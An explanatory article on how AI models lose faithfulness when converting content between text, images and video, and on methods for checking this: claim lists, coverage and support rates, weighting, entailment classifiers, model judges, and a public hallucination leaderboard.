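# How faithfulness is lost when AI models convert content between formats, and how to check for it

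## What a faithful conversion keeps, drops and adds

AI models now routinely convert content from one form into another. Companies use them to turn written reports into narrated slides, newspapers to turn articles into short videos, and hospitals to turn scanned letters into searchable text. A conversion takes existing content, called the source, and produces new content, called the output, in a different format or modality. A format is a form such as a slide or a video, and a modality is the kind of signal that carries the content, which can be text, image, sound or video.

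Many people who rely on an output never look at its source. A manager may watch a video made from a report instead of reading the report, for example. The output therefore needs to agree with the source, and researchers call this agreement faithfulness. The concern is older than today's chatbots. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that the term "hallucination" entered machine translation research as a name for translations unrelated to the source text, then spread to research on summaries, tables and pictures.

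### Faithful to the source, true to the world

An output is faithful if it agrees with its source, even if the source is wrong, and factual if it agrees with the world, whatever the source contains. Suppose a document incorrectly gives 2001 as the year Google was founded. A slide that repeats this year is faithful but false, while one that gives the correct year, 1998, is factual but unfaithful. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) classifies the 1998 answer as a hallucination.

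Many users would welcome the slide with 1998, which makes this kind of failure easy to miss. It also happens with single letters. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) points out that a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text and answers in text) will often return "problem" when the page has the typo "prbolem". In a contract, a medical record or an old manuscript, the misspelling may be what the reader needs to see. Someone who notices an error in a source can put the correction in a note beside the output, so the reader knows there was a decision to make, which a silent correction would hide.

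Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) argued in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that a summary may go beyond its source and use background knowledge, as long as the result is true. One article they studied covered a London mayoral election without giving the year; the journalist's summary added "2016", and so did one of the models. But their results weaken the case for allowing such additions. Annotators compared single-sentence model summaries with 500 BBC articles and found hallucinated content in more than 70 percent of the summaries. Most of this content was information that wasn't in the article, and over 90 percent of that information was wrong. Those systems are long obsolete, so the rates are of little use today, but a reader who has only the output still cannot tell a correct addition from an incorrect one.

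Liu and colleagues suggest stating a "conflict policy", a rule for which source to follow when two conflict. In their example, a passage says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where he lives answers that he is fictional and has no address. Researchers who study summaries may call that answer a hallucination, while those who study general question answering may not. For a conversion, the policy is to follow the material being converted unless the person who orders the conversion asks for something else.

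### How an output departs from its source

Hallucination is output content that contradicts the source or has no support in it. Omission is the loss of source content that the output should include. An output can also keep every fact but change how much emphasis it gets, how certain it sounds or who it is attributed to. A short source can serve as an example: "Police said the fire may have started in the kitchen. A tenant died. The building stays shut until Monday."

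| Departure | What the output contains |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | "Police said the fire may have started in the garage." |
| Unsupported addition | "A tenant, a retired teacher, died." |
| Omission | The kitchen and the closure, with no mention of the death |
| Shift of certainty | "Police said the fire started in the kitchen." |
| Shift of attribution | "The fire may have started in the kitchen." |
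| Shift of emphasis | Five sentences on the closure, and the death in a final subordinate clause |

Research papers define "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination in different ways, so it helps to check each paper's definition. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) defines an extrinsic hallucination as an addition that nobody can verify against the source. *The Map of Misbelief*, published the following month, defines it as content not grounded in the model's training data. The terms "contradiction" and "unsupported addition" avoid this confusion.

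Definitions also differ on whether unverifiable claims count as hallucinations. Under Liu and colleagues' formal definition, an output contains a hallucination only if at least one of its claims is false. A claim that the reference can neither confirm nor refute is labeled "unknown" and does not count, so the retired teacher would pass. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, use a wider definition for descriptions of images. Their annotators marked factual claims that the image could not verify, but not hedged wording such as "it looks like". For conversions, the wider definition seems better because the audience will assume the teacher came from the source.

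Omission needs a separate check, because searching the output for errors won't reveal it. Mickus and colleagues deliberately assessed only whether a description was true of the image, not whether it was complete, so a caption of just the word "outdoors" could get a perfect mark.

These shifts are harder to catch than a wrong fact. Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026), in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, had models retell about 2,000 news articles as summaries and as stories. One article reported that a man had persuaded his former partner to come to his home and had then allegedly raped her. In the retelling, the conversation "escalated into an alleged sexual assault". This wording omits the alleged attacker, though nothing in the retelling contradicts the article. The team audited 1,445 stories claim by claim and found 562 that contained nothing contradicting the source. Of those 562,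 34 percent still had a detected distortion of responsibility, meaning that the story omitted the person who did the harm, swapped perpetrator and victim, or dropped the link between a stated cause and its effect. That share depends heavily on how strict the judging model is, since two judges agreed on the distortion in only 27 of the stories.

Paraphrasing often changes how certain a claim sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers, and between 37.5 and 64 percent of the paraphrases changed the degree of certainty. In rewriting tasks, most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. One radiology report gave a lung disease as one of several possible explanations, and the paraphrase gave it as the explanation. Omissions can also change a text's emphasis. *When Summaries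 Distort Decisions* (2026) treats selective omission as a form of bias in itself, and cites work in which summaries of scientific studies left out the details that limited a finding's scope.

### Why pictures add and captions drop

Copying a file changes none of this, because the copy can hold exactly what the original holds, but a new format can hold different information. The philosopher Fred Dretske (1981), in *Sensation and Perception*, explained the difference with a cup of coffee. Someone who hears "The cup has coffee in it" learns nothing more specific about the cup. Someone who sees a photograph of it also learns roughly how much coffee there is and the cup's size, shape and colour. Dretske says the sentence carries the fact in digital form, without further detail about the cup, and the photograph carries it in analog form, as part of more specific information. The photographer can't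 leave out the extra detail. Similarly, a writer can say that a yellow ball lies between a red one and a blue one without saying which is on the left, but an illustrator has to put one of them there.

Dretske quantifies the information lost when a detailed reading is converted into a category. A speedometer with 100 equally likely readings carries about 6.65 bits of information (log₂ 100). If a device converts those readings into tones, with one tone for all speeds from 25 to 49 miles per hour, that tone carries 2 bits, because it narrows 100 possibilities to 25. The driver gains a useful classification, "third gear", but can't recover the exact speed, such as 43, from the tone. A caption likewise classifies what is in a photograph and loses detail that can't be recovered from the caption.

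If the device runs backwards, someone hears the tone and has to set the needle to one of 25 speeds. The tone doesn't contain the roughly 4.6 bits needed to choose among them. An image generator that works from text is in this position all the time. It has to supply forced detail, which is anything the new format requires the model to specify although the source leaves it open, such as a face or a tone of voice. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) gives the example of "a man counting money in a car". The picture needs banknotes of some currency and a steering wheel on one side or the other, so it suggests a country that the text doesn't mention.

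To reduce forced detail, an illustrator can turn a face away, crop the room or draw in outline, and Hutchinson and colleagues propose deliberately ambiguous images, but some forced detail always remains. Descriptions and depictions leave different things open, and a picture has no ordinary way to show "may have", "police said" or "nobody was hurt". Converting text to an image therefore tends to drop hedges and attributions and add details such as faces and furniture.

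The loss can be measured when models convert images to text. Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Identity Mapping*, had vision-language models describe photographs of cats and dogs from 37 breeds in detail, then asked a language model to name the animal from the description alone. It got the species right almost every time. It got the breed right for 41 percent of the descriptions by the best of the three models and 15 percent by the weakest. Part of the gap comes from misnaming rather than omission, so the experiment does not separate what a caption must drop from what these models got wrong. Still, no caption of usable length could include everything in the photograph, so someone has to decide whether the breed matters.

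### Which additions a picture may carry

If every picture made from text has to include details the text doesn't specify, "nothing added" can't be the standard for faithfulness. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (Kasaei and Rohban, 2025) does define hallucination that way. It counts any object, attribute or relation in a generated image that the prompt neither states nor implies, such as oranges among the apples for "a bowl of apples" or a man in a white coat for "a doctor". The definition is meant to expose bias, and it works well for that across a thousand pictures of doctors. But if it is used to judge pictures one at a time, every picture of a doctor fails, because each has to show clothing that the prompt didn't specify.

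A usable standard is that the output may add nothing that a reasonable viewer would take as a claim of the source. The philosophy of lying offers some support for this. *How pictures can lie* (Oxford University Press, 2019) discusses a front page of The Mirror from August 1997, with a photograph edited so that Diana, Princess of Wales, and Dodi Fayed seemed about to kiss. The essay's test is deniability. If a reader had complained, the newspaper could not truthfully have replied that it never claimed the two were facing each other, because printing the picture committed it to that claim. *An empirical perspective on pictorial lies* (Viebahn and Wiegmann, 2023) put cases of insincere communication to 623 people and found that everyday use of the word "lie" extends to pictures.

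The same question works for forced detail. If someone asks about the blue tiles in a cartoon of the kitchen fire, the publisher can honestly answer that nobody claimed the tiles were blue. Lewerentz and Viebahn, in *Truth and directness in pictorial assertion*, argue that even an accurate, unedited picture can be used to make a false assertion, so a real photograph of a different kitchen could fail even though the cartoon passes.

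A harder test is a generated photograph of an event that no camera recorded. In October 2026 an image circulated of an elderly French couple in their underwear beside masked rioters who had supposedly robbed them of their clothes. Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026) reports that the image came from an AI model and that the incident itself was unconfirmed. The picture can be treated as a conversion of the rumour. The couple's faces and the street are forced detail, which a viewer might forgive in a drawing. But many people think photographs have a firmer connection to the world than other pictures do, an intuition that Cohen and Meskin's *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs* sets out to explain. A viewer who takes the image for a photograph concludes that somebody stood there with a camera and that the robbery happened. The rumour supports neither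 conclusion, so the picture is unfaithful even if every visible detail happens to be right.

Such a picture is still unfaithful when the event it shows is confirmed. Two police officers died in a crash near Middlesbrough in August 2026, and Full Fact's *Fake portraits of police officers killed in crash shared online* (2026) deals with generated images that people passed off as portraits of the officers. Unlike a face for an unnamed bystander, which is forced detail, a face presented as that of a particular dead person is a claim about how that person looked.

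European law uses a similar test. Guidelines issued by the European Commission (2026) in July define a "deep fake" as a picture, recording or video, made or altered with AI, that looks or sounds like a real person, thing, place, organisation or event and that people would wrongly take for genuine or true. The law firm Stephenson Harwood says the assessment is holistic and made case by case, and Reed Smith, another firm, notes that it requires no intention to deceive. The legal category covers only some unfaithful conversions, however. For example, a cartoon that wrongly puts the fire in the garage is unfaithful but isn't a deep fake.

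Viewers differ in what they take as a claim, and Park and colleagues found similar disagreement about text. Three of them independently relabelled 50 cases on which their model judges had split. On the 18 cases where the dispute was whether the narrator's point of view justified a change, their agreement was slightly worse than chance (a Fleiss' kappa of −0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). These cases were selected for being hard, so the figure does not mean that people disagree everywhere, but it does mean that appealing to "a reasonable viewer" will not settle every case. It helps to name the audience and the place of publication before judging, because people read the same drawing differently in a children's book and under a news headline. If part of that audience would still read a detail as fact, changing the style or adding a caption is usually easier than settling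 whether the detail counts as a claim.

### Where errors enter

A typical vision-language model has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a connector translates those numbers into a form that a language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. The encoder may lose details such as small print or a distant face. The language model chooses each word partly from the image and partly from what usually follows in the text it was trained on, so when the two conflict, it may write the usual word instead of the one that matches the image.

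Lee and colleagues tested this with fully legible pages on which they had altered about 5 percent of the characters. On scrambled English words, traditional character-recognition programs, which have essentially no language model, never restored the original word. Vision-language models restored it between 0 percent of the time (Gemini-3-Flash) and 59 percent (olmOCR-2-7B, a model built for reading documents), with Qwen3.5-4B at 27 percent. Errors on unaltered neighbouring words also rose, up to sevenfold in one model. The Gemini-3-Flash result suggests that having a language model does not necessarily cause a system to restore the original words.

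Image generators convert text into pictures. In the common diffusion design, the system encodes the prompt as numbers, then starts from random noise and removes it step by step to form a picture that fits the prompt. It can leave out an element of the prompt or give a colour to the wrong object. It fills in whatever the prompt leaves open using patterns from its training images and the random starting noise, so two runs of the same prompt produce different faces.

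Even a model that can both write and draw can be more accurate in one format than the other. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) tested how well ChatGPT-5 could reproduce film posters from memory, both as images and as written descriptions. The images failed about 6 percent of the checklist items and the descriptions failed 45 percent. Roughly three quarters of the errors in the descriptions were wrong or invented details. This was not a conversion, because the model had no source to work from, but it shows that a model can fail to describe what it can draw.

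Most products chain several models together. In the set-up behind *HalDec-Bench* (2026), a test for programs that detect errors in captions, for example, a language model receives an object category and writes a description of three or four sentences, and an image generator draws from that description. A system that makes a video from an article may add a scriptwriting step before this and a synthetic voice after it. If each model receives only the previous model's output, later models can't recover details missing from the script, and any invented details reach the image generator as instructions.

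Meaning drift is change of meaning that accumulates over one or more conversions, even where each step looks plausible. In Belem and colleagues' medical material, one round of paraphrase by Claude 4.5 Haiku raised the certainty of 20 percent of the sentences, and five rounds raised it in 40 percent. In *Learning How to Ask*, Diesendruck, Lin and colleagues (2024) started from the words "a happy day", generated an image, captioned it, and repeated the cycle with the new caption. The pictures moved from a wedding photo shoot to a walk in a garden, and all of them fitted the original three words. Comparing each picture with the caption just before it would have revealed few problems, so a check on a chain of models has to go back to the original source.

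## Listing what must survive before converting

To compare an output with its source, a checker needs a record of what the source contains, usually a list of atomic claims. An atomic claim is the smallest statement that someone can judge supported or unsupported by itself. It's best to write the list before the output exists, because a person who has just watched a polished video is likely to list what the video mentions. For the same reason, annotators for *RubricBench* (2026), a test set of checklists for grading AI answers, write every item without seeing the answers, "to prevent post-hoc bias".

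Scoring text claim by claim goes back to *FActScore* (2023), which splits a model's text, such as a biography, into atomic facts and reports the share that a knowledge source supports. This method misses omissions because it checks only the facts in the output. A conversion check also needs a list of what must survive, drawn from the original content.

### From an email to a list

For example, a building manager might send this email: "The lift in Building B will be closed from Monday 9 March to Thursday 12 March. Firefighters can still use it. The closure affects about 40 people on floors 4 to 6. Please send deliveries to Dock 2, not to reception. The contractor expects to reopen the lift on Friday but can't promise it."

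| No. | Claim | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lift in Building B will be closed. | Vital |
| 2 | The closure starts on Monday 9 March. | Vital |
| 3 | The closure lasts until Thursday 12 March. | Vital |
| 4 | Firefighters can still use the Building B lift during the closure. | Vital |
| 5 | The closure affects about 40 people on floors 4 to 6. | Useful |
| 6 | During the closure, deliveries go to Dock 2. | Useful |
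| 7 | During the closure, deliveries do not go to reception. | Useful |
| 8 | The contractor expects, but does not promise, to reopen the lift on Friday 13 March. | Vital |

The first step is to split the sentences into claims, though there is no natural place to stop. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which splits into one claim per state but could be split further, down to "California exists". *MedSNIP* (2026), a medical fact-checking project, splits consumer health advice finely, with one claim for each side effect of a drug, but by default keeps each sentence of a clinical case whole. For conversions, a practical rule is to split wherever an output could keep one part and lose the other. A slide could give the right start date and the wrong end date,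 so the email's first sentence becomes three claims.

Each claim then has to make sense on its own, so "it" becomes "the Building B lift" and "Friday" becomes "Friday 13 March". Negations, hedges, exceptions and attributions stay with the claims they limit. If the splitter separated the hedge from claim 8, the list would contain "the lift will reopen on Friday", which the email doesn't say. The instructions in *The Warrant Gap* (2026) require every name, number, date, place and qualifier to appear in at least one claim, with nothing added.

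Software can do part of this check. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) extracts the names, dates and numbers from a sentence and rejects any list of claims that omits one of them, because losing a single name or date can reverse a later verdict. But the check accepts a date that appears in any claim, even the wrong one. It would pass a list that attached Thursday to the reopening, so someone still has to read the list.

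The list also has to copy the source's mistakes. *MedSNIP* tells its splitter not to correct claims that look wrong. If the email had said "Monday 10 March", the list should keep that wording, and the checker should ask the manager whether the day or the date is right.

Making this list takes time. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), a model drafted the claims and two people corrected them. They needed 35.7 seconds per sentence on average, plus 48.2 seconds to agree on a final version. At that pace, a report of 100 sentences would take about two hours and twenty minutes. That may be too long for a routine notice, but the same list can be reused for every slide, video and translation made from the report.

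A picture or video needs a second list, for forced details. For the closed lift, the colour of the doors, the look of the hallway and the voice of a video's narrator are free, because no reasonable viewer would take them as claims made in the email. Smoke, a contractor's logo and a recognisable tenant are forbidden. An "out of order" sign is also forbidden, because it suggests a breakdown and the email gives no reason for the closure. A sign that reads "closed" avoids this problem.

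### Two numbers for one output

Suppose a model turns the email into this script: "The lift in Building B is closed from Monday 9 March to Thursday 12 March for a motor repair. The closure affects about 40 people on floors 4 to 6. Send deliveries to Dock 2, not to reception. The lift in Building A stays open. The Building B lift will reopen on Friday 13 March."

The script keeps six of the eight claims. It omits the firefighters, turns the contractor's expectation into a promise, and adds the motor repair and the lift in Building A. When the script is split in the same way, it contains nine claims, and the email supports six of them.

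Coverage = required source claims that appear in the output ÷ all required source claims = 6 ÷ 8 = 75 percent

Support rate = output claims that the source supports ÷ all output claims = 6 ÷ 9 = 67 percent

Either number can be perfect while the other is poor. The single sentence "The lift in Building B will be closed" has a support rate of 100 percent but a coverage of 12.5 percent. A script that repeats the whole email and adds eight invented claims has a coverage of 100 percent but a support rate of 50 percent.

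Commercial products show the same gap. *UniPPTBench* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested several products on making slides from documents averaging 128 pages. A model judge (a language model that grades another model's output) scored the slides out of 10. Manus and Kimi scored almost equally on coverage of the key points, at 9.55 and 9.48, but on the share of slide claims that the documents supported, Manus scored 6.26 and Kimi 8.28.

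The result also depends on what counts as covered. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) count a claim as covered only if a careful reader who had only the output would be confident that the claim is true. Zhao and colleagues give half a mark for partial coverage. Giving half a mark to the promise of a Friday reopening would raise the script's coverage to 81 percent, but the promise should get no marks, because someone who relies on it may arrive on Friday and find the lift still closed.

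### How importance changes the verdict

The calculation above treats all eight claims as equal, which *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists among the basic assumptions of *FActScore*. Now take a second script that keeps the firefighters and the hedge, but omits the number of people affected and the warning about reception. Its coverage is also 75 percent. With a weight of 3 for each vital claim and 1 for each useful one, the formula becomes:

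Weighted coverage = total weight of covered claims ÷ total weight of all required claims

The first script now gets 12 ÷ 18, or 67 percent, and the second gets 16 ÷ 18, or 89 percent.

One serious error barely changes the average score of a longer text. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, took model answers to 6,733 questions and removed or falsified the most important piece of information in each, such as the word "eight" in an answer about the number of planets. The *FActScore* result stayed about the same when the key fact was missing and fell by only 5 to 7 percent when it was wrong. The answers to open-ended questions contained about 29 claims on average, so one false claim lowers the score by about 3 percentage points.

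Choosing the weights is harder. Jafari and colleagues have a model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for centrality to the topic. *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for checking veterinary answers, rates each claim from 1 to 5 by how much harm could follow if it were wrong and a vet acted on it. The rating is then raised to the power of 2.426, so that if all five ratings are equally common, the claims rated 5 carry half the total weight. Veterinary experts agreed less about harm (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about whether a passage supported a claim (0.62). Weights are therefore partly a matter of judgment. They also depend on the reader, since the firefighters matter more in a notice for fire wardens than in one for couriers. Whoever orders the conversion should set the weights before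 seeing the output.

In Kartáč and colleagues' tests, weighting clearly helped only the score for the total amount of unsupported harm, raising its correlation with the experts from 0.67 to 0.74 with Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge. When they expressed the result as a share of total harm, weighted scores matched the experts about as well as unweighted ones. Even when weighted, a share can make one dangerous error look small if there are many harmless claims. Wanner and colleagues also use a simpler rule, which flags an answer if any vital claim is missing or wrong. This seems the better rule for a conversion, with the percentages kept for comparing systems. It would reject the first lift script and pass the second, if the second added nothing serious.

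Vital claims also deserve a human check. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,913 Japanese claims, and all six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones.

### How claim splitting goes wrong

A claim list is also a conversion of the source, so it can omit content or include claims that aren't in the source. Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify, their tool for splitting text into claims, with three others on the same collection of chatbot answers, using GPT-4o for all four.

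| Splitter | Claims produced | Claims that the text supports (percent) | Checkable details captured (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2 | 56.1 |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0 | 87.6 |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6 | 87.4 |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1 | 92.2 |

VeriScore's claims were almost all correct, but it missed more than 40% of the details. DnD captured the most details but also produced about 3,000 claims that the text didn't support. A checker that used such a list would penalize a faithful output for the splitter's errors. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that changing the splitter changed the *FActScore* results for identical biographies, and recommends removing any claim that the original sentence doesn't support. Support rates are comparable only if the same splitter produced both lists.

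Claims can also lose their context. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith supported government regulations. A splitter might write "John Smith supports government regulations". A fact-checker who finds that he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare would mark the claim false, although the original sentence is true. Metropolitansky and Larson added all the missing context to each claim and checked both versions against web searches. Between 11.5 and 13.5 percent of the claims got a different verdict, depending on the splitter and search engine. Checking a conversion against a fixed source removes some of this risk, but a claim without context can still be ambiguous if a long report discusses two lifts or two people named John Smith.

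Keeping all the context in one claim also causes problems, because its parts are then judged together. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, use the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If the splitter drops the exclusion, the figure looks wrong beside any source that counts those departments. If the whole sentence stays together, a wrong year makes everything in it count as false. A lenient judge can instead pass a claim when only part of it is supported, and *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that this often happened with multi-part claims. If claims 6 and 7 of the email were one claim, an output that mentioned only Dock 2 might pass.

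*TriQua* keeps a core statement and attaches each qualifier separately, so a wrong year deducts one point without affecting the population figure. This locates errors well, but a lost hedge also deducts only one point, which is too little when the hedge is vital. *The Warrant Gap* tests another remedy by judging each fragment again with the full original claim beside it. A checker can do the same by storing the source sentence with every claim.

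Splitters built for fact-checking may also discard content that a conversion must keep. Claimify removes unverifiable content and skips a sentence if it can't determine its meaning. Another tool in the comparison, Factcheck-GPT, classes commands as non-claims, so "Please send deliveries to Dock 2" could be left out. The list for a conversion should include instructions and opinions, and an ambiguous sentence should go back to its author.

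Newer models seem to split passages into claims better. Kartáč and colleagues inspected 120 passages that Gemini 3 Flash had split and found problems in 11. Five had slightly changed the meaning, three were not fully split, two had unresolved references and one contained uninformative claims. None had invented or omitted anything. But most of the passages were only about a sentence long. For complete claim lists from scientific texts, *PaperTrail* (2026) found no benchmark with agreed correct answers, so there is no reliable error rate for long reports.

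Very short texts may not need splitting. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger also tested short claims that came with their evidence, and models did slightly better when they judged each claim whole than when they used any of the splitting methods.

### Claims or questions

Instead of listing claims, a checker can write questions from the source and answer them from the output alone. For "When will the lift reopen?", the answer from the email is "Friday, but the contractor can't promise it", while the answer from the script is just "Friday", which shows that the hedge was lost.

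*Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) compares three automatic ways of finding omissions. One compares claims in pairs, one compares answers to questions, and one gives a model both texts and asks it directly what is missing. People who reviewed the results for 50 samples judged the claim method fully correct on 48 percent, the question method on 66 percent and the direct request on 88 percent.

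The low figure for claims is at least partly due to the pairing, because the model compared two claims at a time without the surrounding text. The number of pairs also grows quickly, and eight source claims and nine output claims require 200 comparisons. Judging each source claim against the whole output avoids both problems and requires only eight judgments for the lift script.

The direct request used little compute and was accurate, but its results varied more from model to model, and with long texts it sometimes failed to match the same fact in different words. It also gives less detail about what was checked. Asking questions worked better on reworded facts, but questions drawn only from the source find additions only by accident. No question about the email would reveal the lift in Building A, so Dejl and colleagues draw questions from both texts.

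For text, a list of claims checked against the whole output works better than questions, because it measures coverage directly and shows which claim failed. Questions are more useful when the output is hard to split into claims, as with a picture, or when the checker wants to know what viewers understood from a video. The two methods are easy to combine by turning each vital claim into a question, but the question has to leave the answer open. For example, "Is the Friday reopening only an expectation?" gives away the hedge it should test.

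## Checking text rewritten as another kind of text

A claim list breaks the checking into small questions that someone still has to answer. One person can compare nine claims with an email in a few minutes, but a company that summarises thousands of documents a day, or a hospital where software drafts every clinic note, needs a program to do most of the checking. This is easiest when the source and output are both text, because the program can compare them directly. It usually uses either a small classifier, trained to decide whether one text implies another, or a model judge.

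### Does the source imply this sentence?

The classifier's task is known as entailment, or natural language inference. It learns from pairs of texts labelled by whether the first implies the second. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) describes checking a conversion by using the source as the first text (the premise) and the output as the second (the hypothesis). For the lift notice, the premise is the manager's email and a hypothesis might be "The Building B lift will reopen on Friday 13 March". The classifier returns a score, often between 0 and 1. A good classifier gives this hypothesis a low score, because the contractor in the email only expects to reopen the lift.

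Someone then has to choose the score below which a sentence fails. Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, uses 0.5 for its classifier, HHEM.

Early classifiers worked with short texts. One called SummaC compares single sentences of the summary with single sentences of the source and combines the scores. This can fail when the support spans several sentences. For example, the claim that firefighters can still use the Building B lift during the closure needs two sentences of the email, because the one about firefighters calls the lift "it". A classifier's performance also depends on its training pairs. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* reports that in 2019, when researchers first used entailment to check summaries, the standard training collections transferred poorly. Some later developers had GPT-4 write unsupported claims as training examples.

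Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared classifiers and model judges on summaries that people had already labelled. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faithful summaries that a check passes and the share of unfaithful ones that it flags, so guessing gives 50 percent.

| Check | AggreFact (older summarisers) | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench |
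|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, whole summary | 76.6 | 64.4 | 52.6 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, claim by claim | 73.2 | 67.7 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4o as judge, whole summary | 81.6 | 82.6 | 65.9 |
| o3-mini-high as judge, whole summary | 82.1 | 79.8 | 68.8 |

FaithBench is deliberately difficult. Its developers picked 75 articles on which existing detectors disagreed most often, collected summaries of each from ten models, and had people mark the hallucinations. HHEM was one of the detectors used to pick the articles, which lowers its score. The summarisers, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, so their hallucinations may not resemble those of current models. FaithBench still shows that a check can score respectably on older summaries but do little better than guessing on difficult ones.

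HHEM-2.1-Open has about 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so running it on every output takes very little compute. That makes it useful for sorting a large batch and sending the low-scoring outputs to a person. It isn't accurate enough to show that any one summary is faithful.

### Showing the judge what people marked

A model judge can do better if it is given people's judgments of similar outputs. Tamber and colleagues built FaithJudge on this idea. People read an article and several summaries, and mark each passage that the article doesn't support. They label the passage "unwanted" if it contradicts the article or has no support, "benign" if it is missing from the article but general knowledge supports it, and "questionable" if they can't decide. The model is then given the article, the marked summaries and a new summary of the same article, and judges whether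 the new one contains a hallucination.

FaithBench has ten summaries per article, so the team could give the judge nine as examples and test it on the tenth. With o3-mini-high as the judge, FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries that had unwanted content (81 percent) and passed 176 of the 203 faithful ones (87 percent), for a balanced accuracy of 84 percent. The best judge without examples reached 68.8 percent. With more examples, the judge caught more hallucinations but also raised slightly more false alarms. Voting among several judges didn't beat o3-mini-high alone.

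FaithJudge still missed almost one in five of the bad summaries. It was also inconsistent on benign additions, passing 50 of 84. The larger obstacle for everyday use is that it needs marked summaries of the same article. This suits a benchmark, where every new model summarises the same articles. An organisation that turns one long report into dozens of briefings could mark the first few by hand and use a judge for the rest. For a single email, marking the examples takes longer than checking the output.

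Human labels also contain errors. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two older collections of labelled summaries and reviewed cases where the models and the label disagreed. When both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from one collection and 55 of 63 from the other. The two reviewers also helped write the paper and could see the models' explanations, which may have swayed them. Even so, when a detector disagrees with a benchmark, the benchmark is sometimes wrong, so small differences between good detectors mean little.

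### What the Vectara leaderboard measures

Vectara also runs a public ranking of models by how often their summaries contain hallucinations. Each model summarises the same articles, HHEM scores every summary, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. A refusal to summarise doesn't count as a hallucination, but it lowers a separate "answer rate".

The first version used about 1,000 articles with a median length of roughly 217 words, and the leading models had nearly the same rates, 1 or 2 percent. Vectara then replaced the dataset with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) from fields such as law, medicine and finance. About half are difficult texts, including a chip maker's reference manual. When the new version launched, just after the release of Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3 percent.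 Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok-4 were all above 10 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6 percent. DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard* lists an update on 11 May 2026. The launch figures predate today's leading models, so they are a poor guide to which model to choose now.

Vectara attributes the higher rates to the longer and harder articles. Results within the new dataset support this, because models hallucinated more on the difficult texts and, in general, more as articles got longer. But Vectara also changed the instructions, which now forbid the model to infer anything and cap the summary at 20 percent of the original length, and replaced the open version of HHEM that scored the old ranking with a commercial one. A rate of 3 percent on the old leaderboard and 10 percent on the new one therefore doesn't show that models got worse. The launch post reports no human check of the new rates,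 so false alarms on long technical texts may account for part of them.

The ranking also leaves out coverage, so a model could do well by copying out parts of the article, as Tamber and colleagues acknowledge.

### Do reasoning models do worse?

Several of the models above 10 percent are reasoning models, which generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Some commentators conclude that reasoning itself makes summaries less faithful. The idea goes back to early 2025, when Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* compared two reasoning models with ordinary models from the same companies. Vectara scored the summaries with HHEM and with pairs of model judges.

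| Model | Hallucination rate by HHEM (percent) | Rate by pairs of model judges (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (ordinary) | 3.9 | 2.0–3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 14.3 | 3.1–4.4 |
| GPT-4o (ordinary) | 1.5 | 1.4–1.9 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 2.4 | 0.9–1.4 |

DeepSeek's reasoning model did worse by either method, though the gap is much smaller with the judges. For OpenAI's pair, the order reverses.

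Vectara's follow-up, *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, tested whether R1's reasoning causes its hallucinations. Vectara gave that reasoning to V3 and asked V3 to write the summary from it. If the reasoning were the cause, V3's hallucination rate should have risen, but it fell from 3.9 to 3.3 percent. Telling V3 to think step by step lowered the rate to 1.5 percent.

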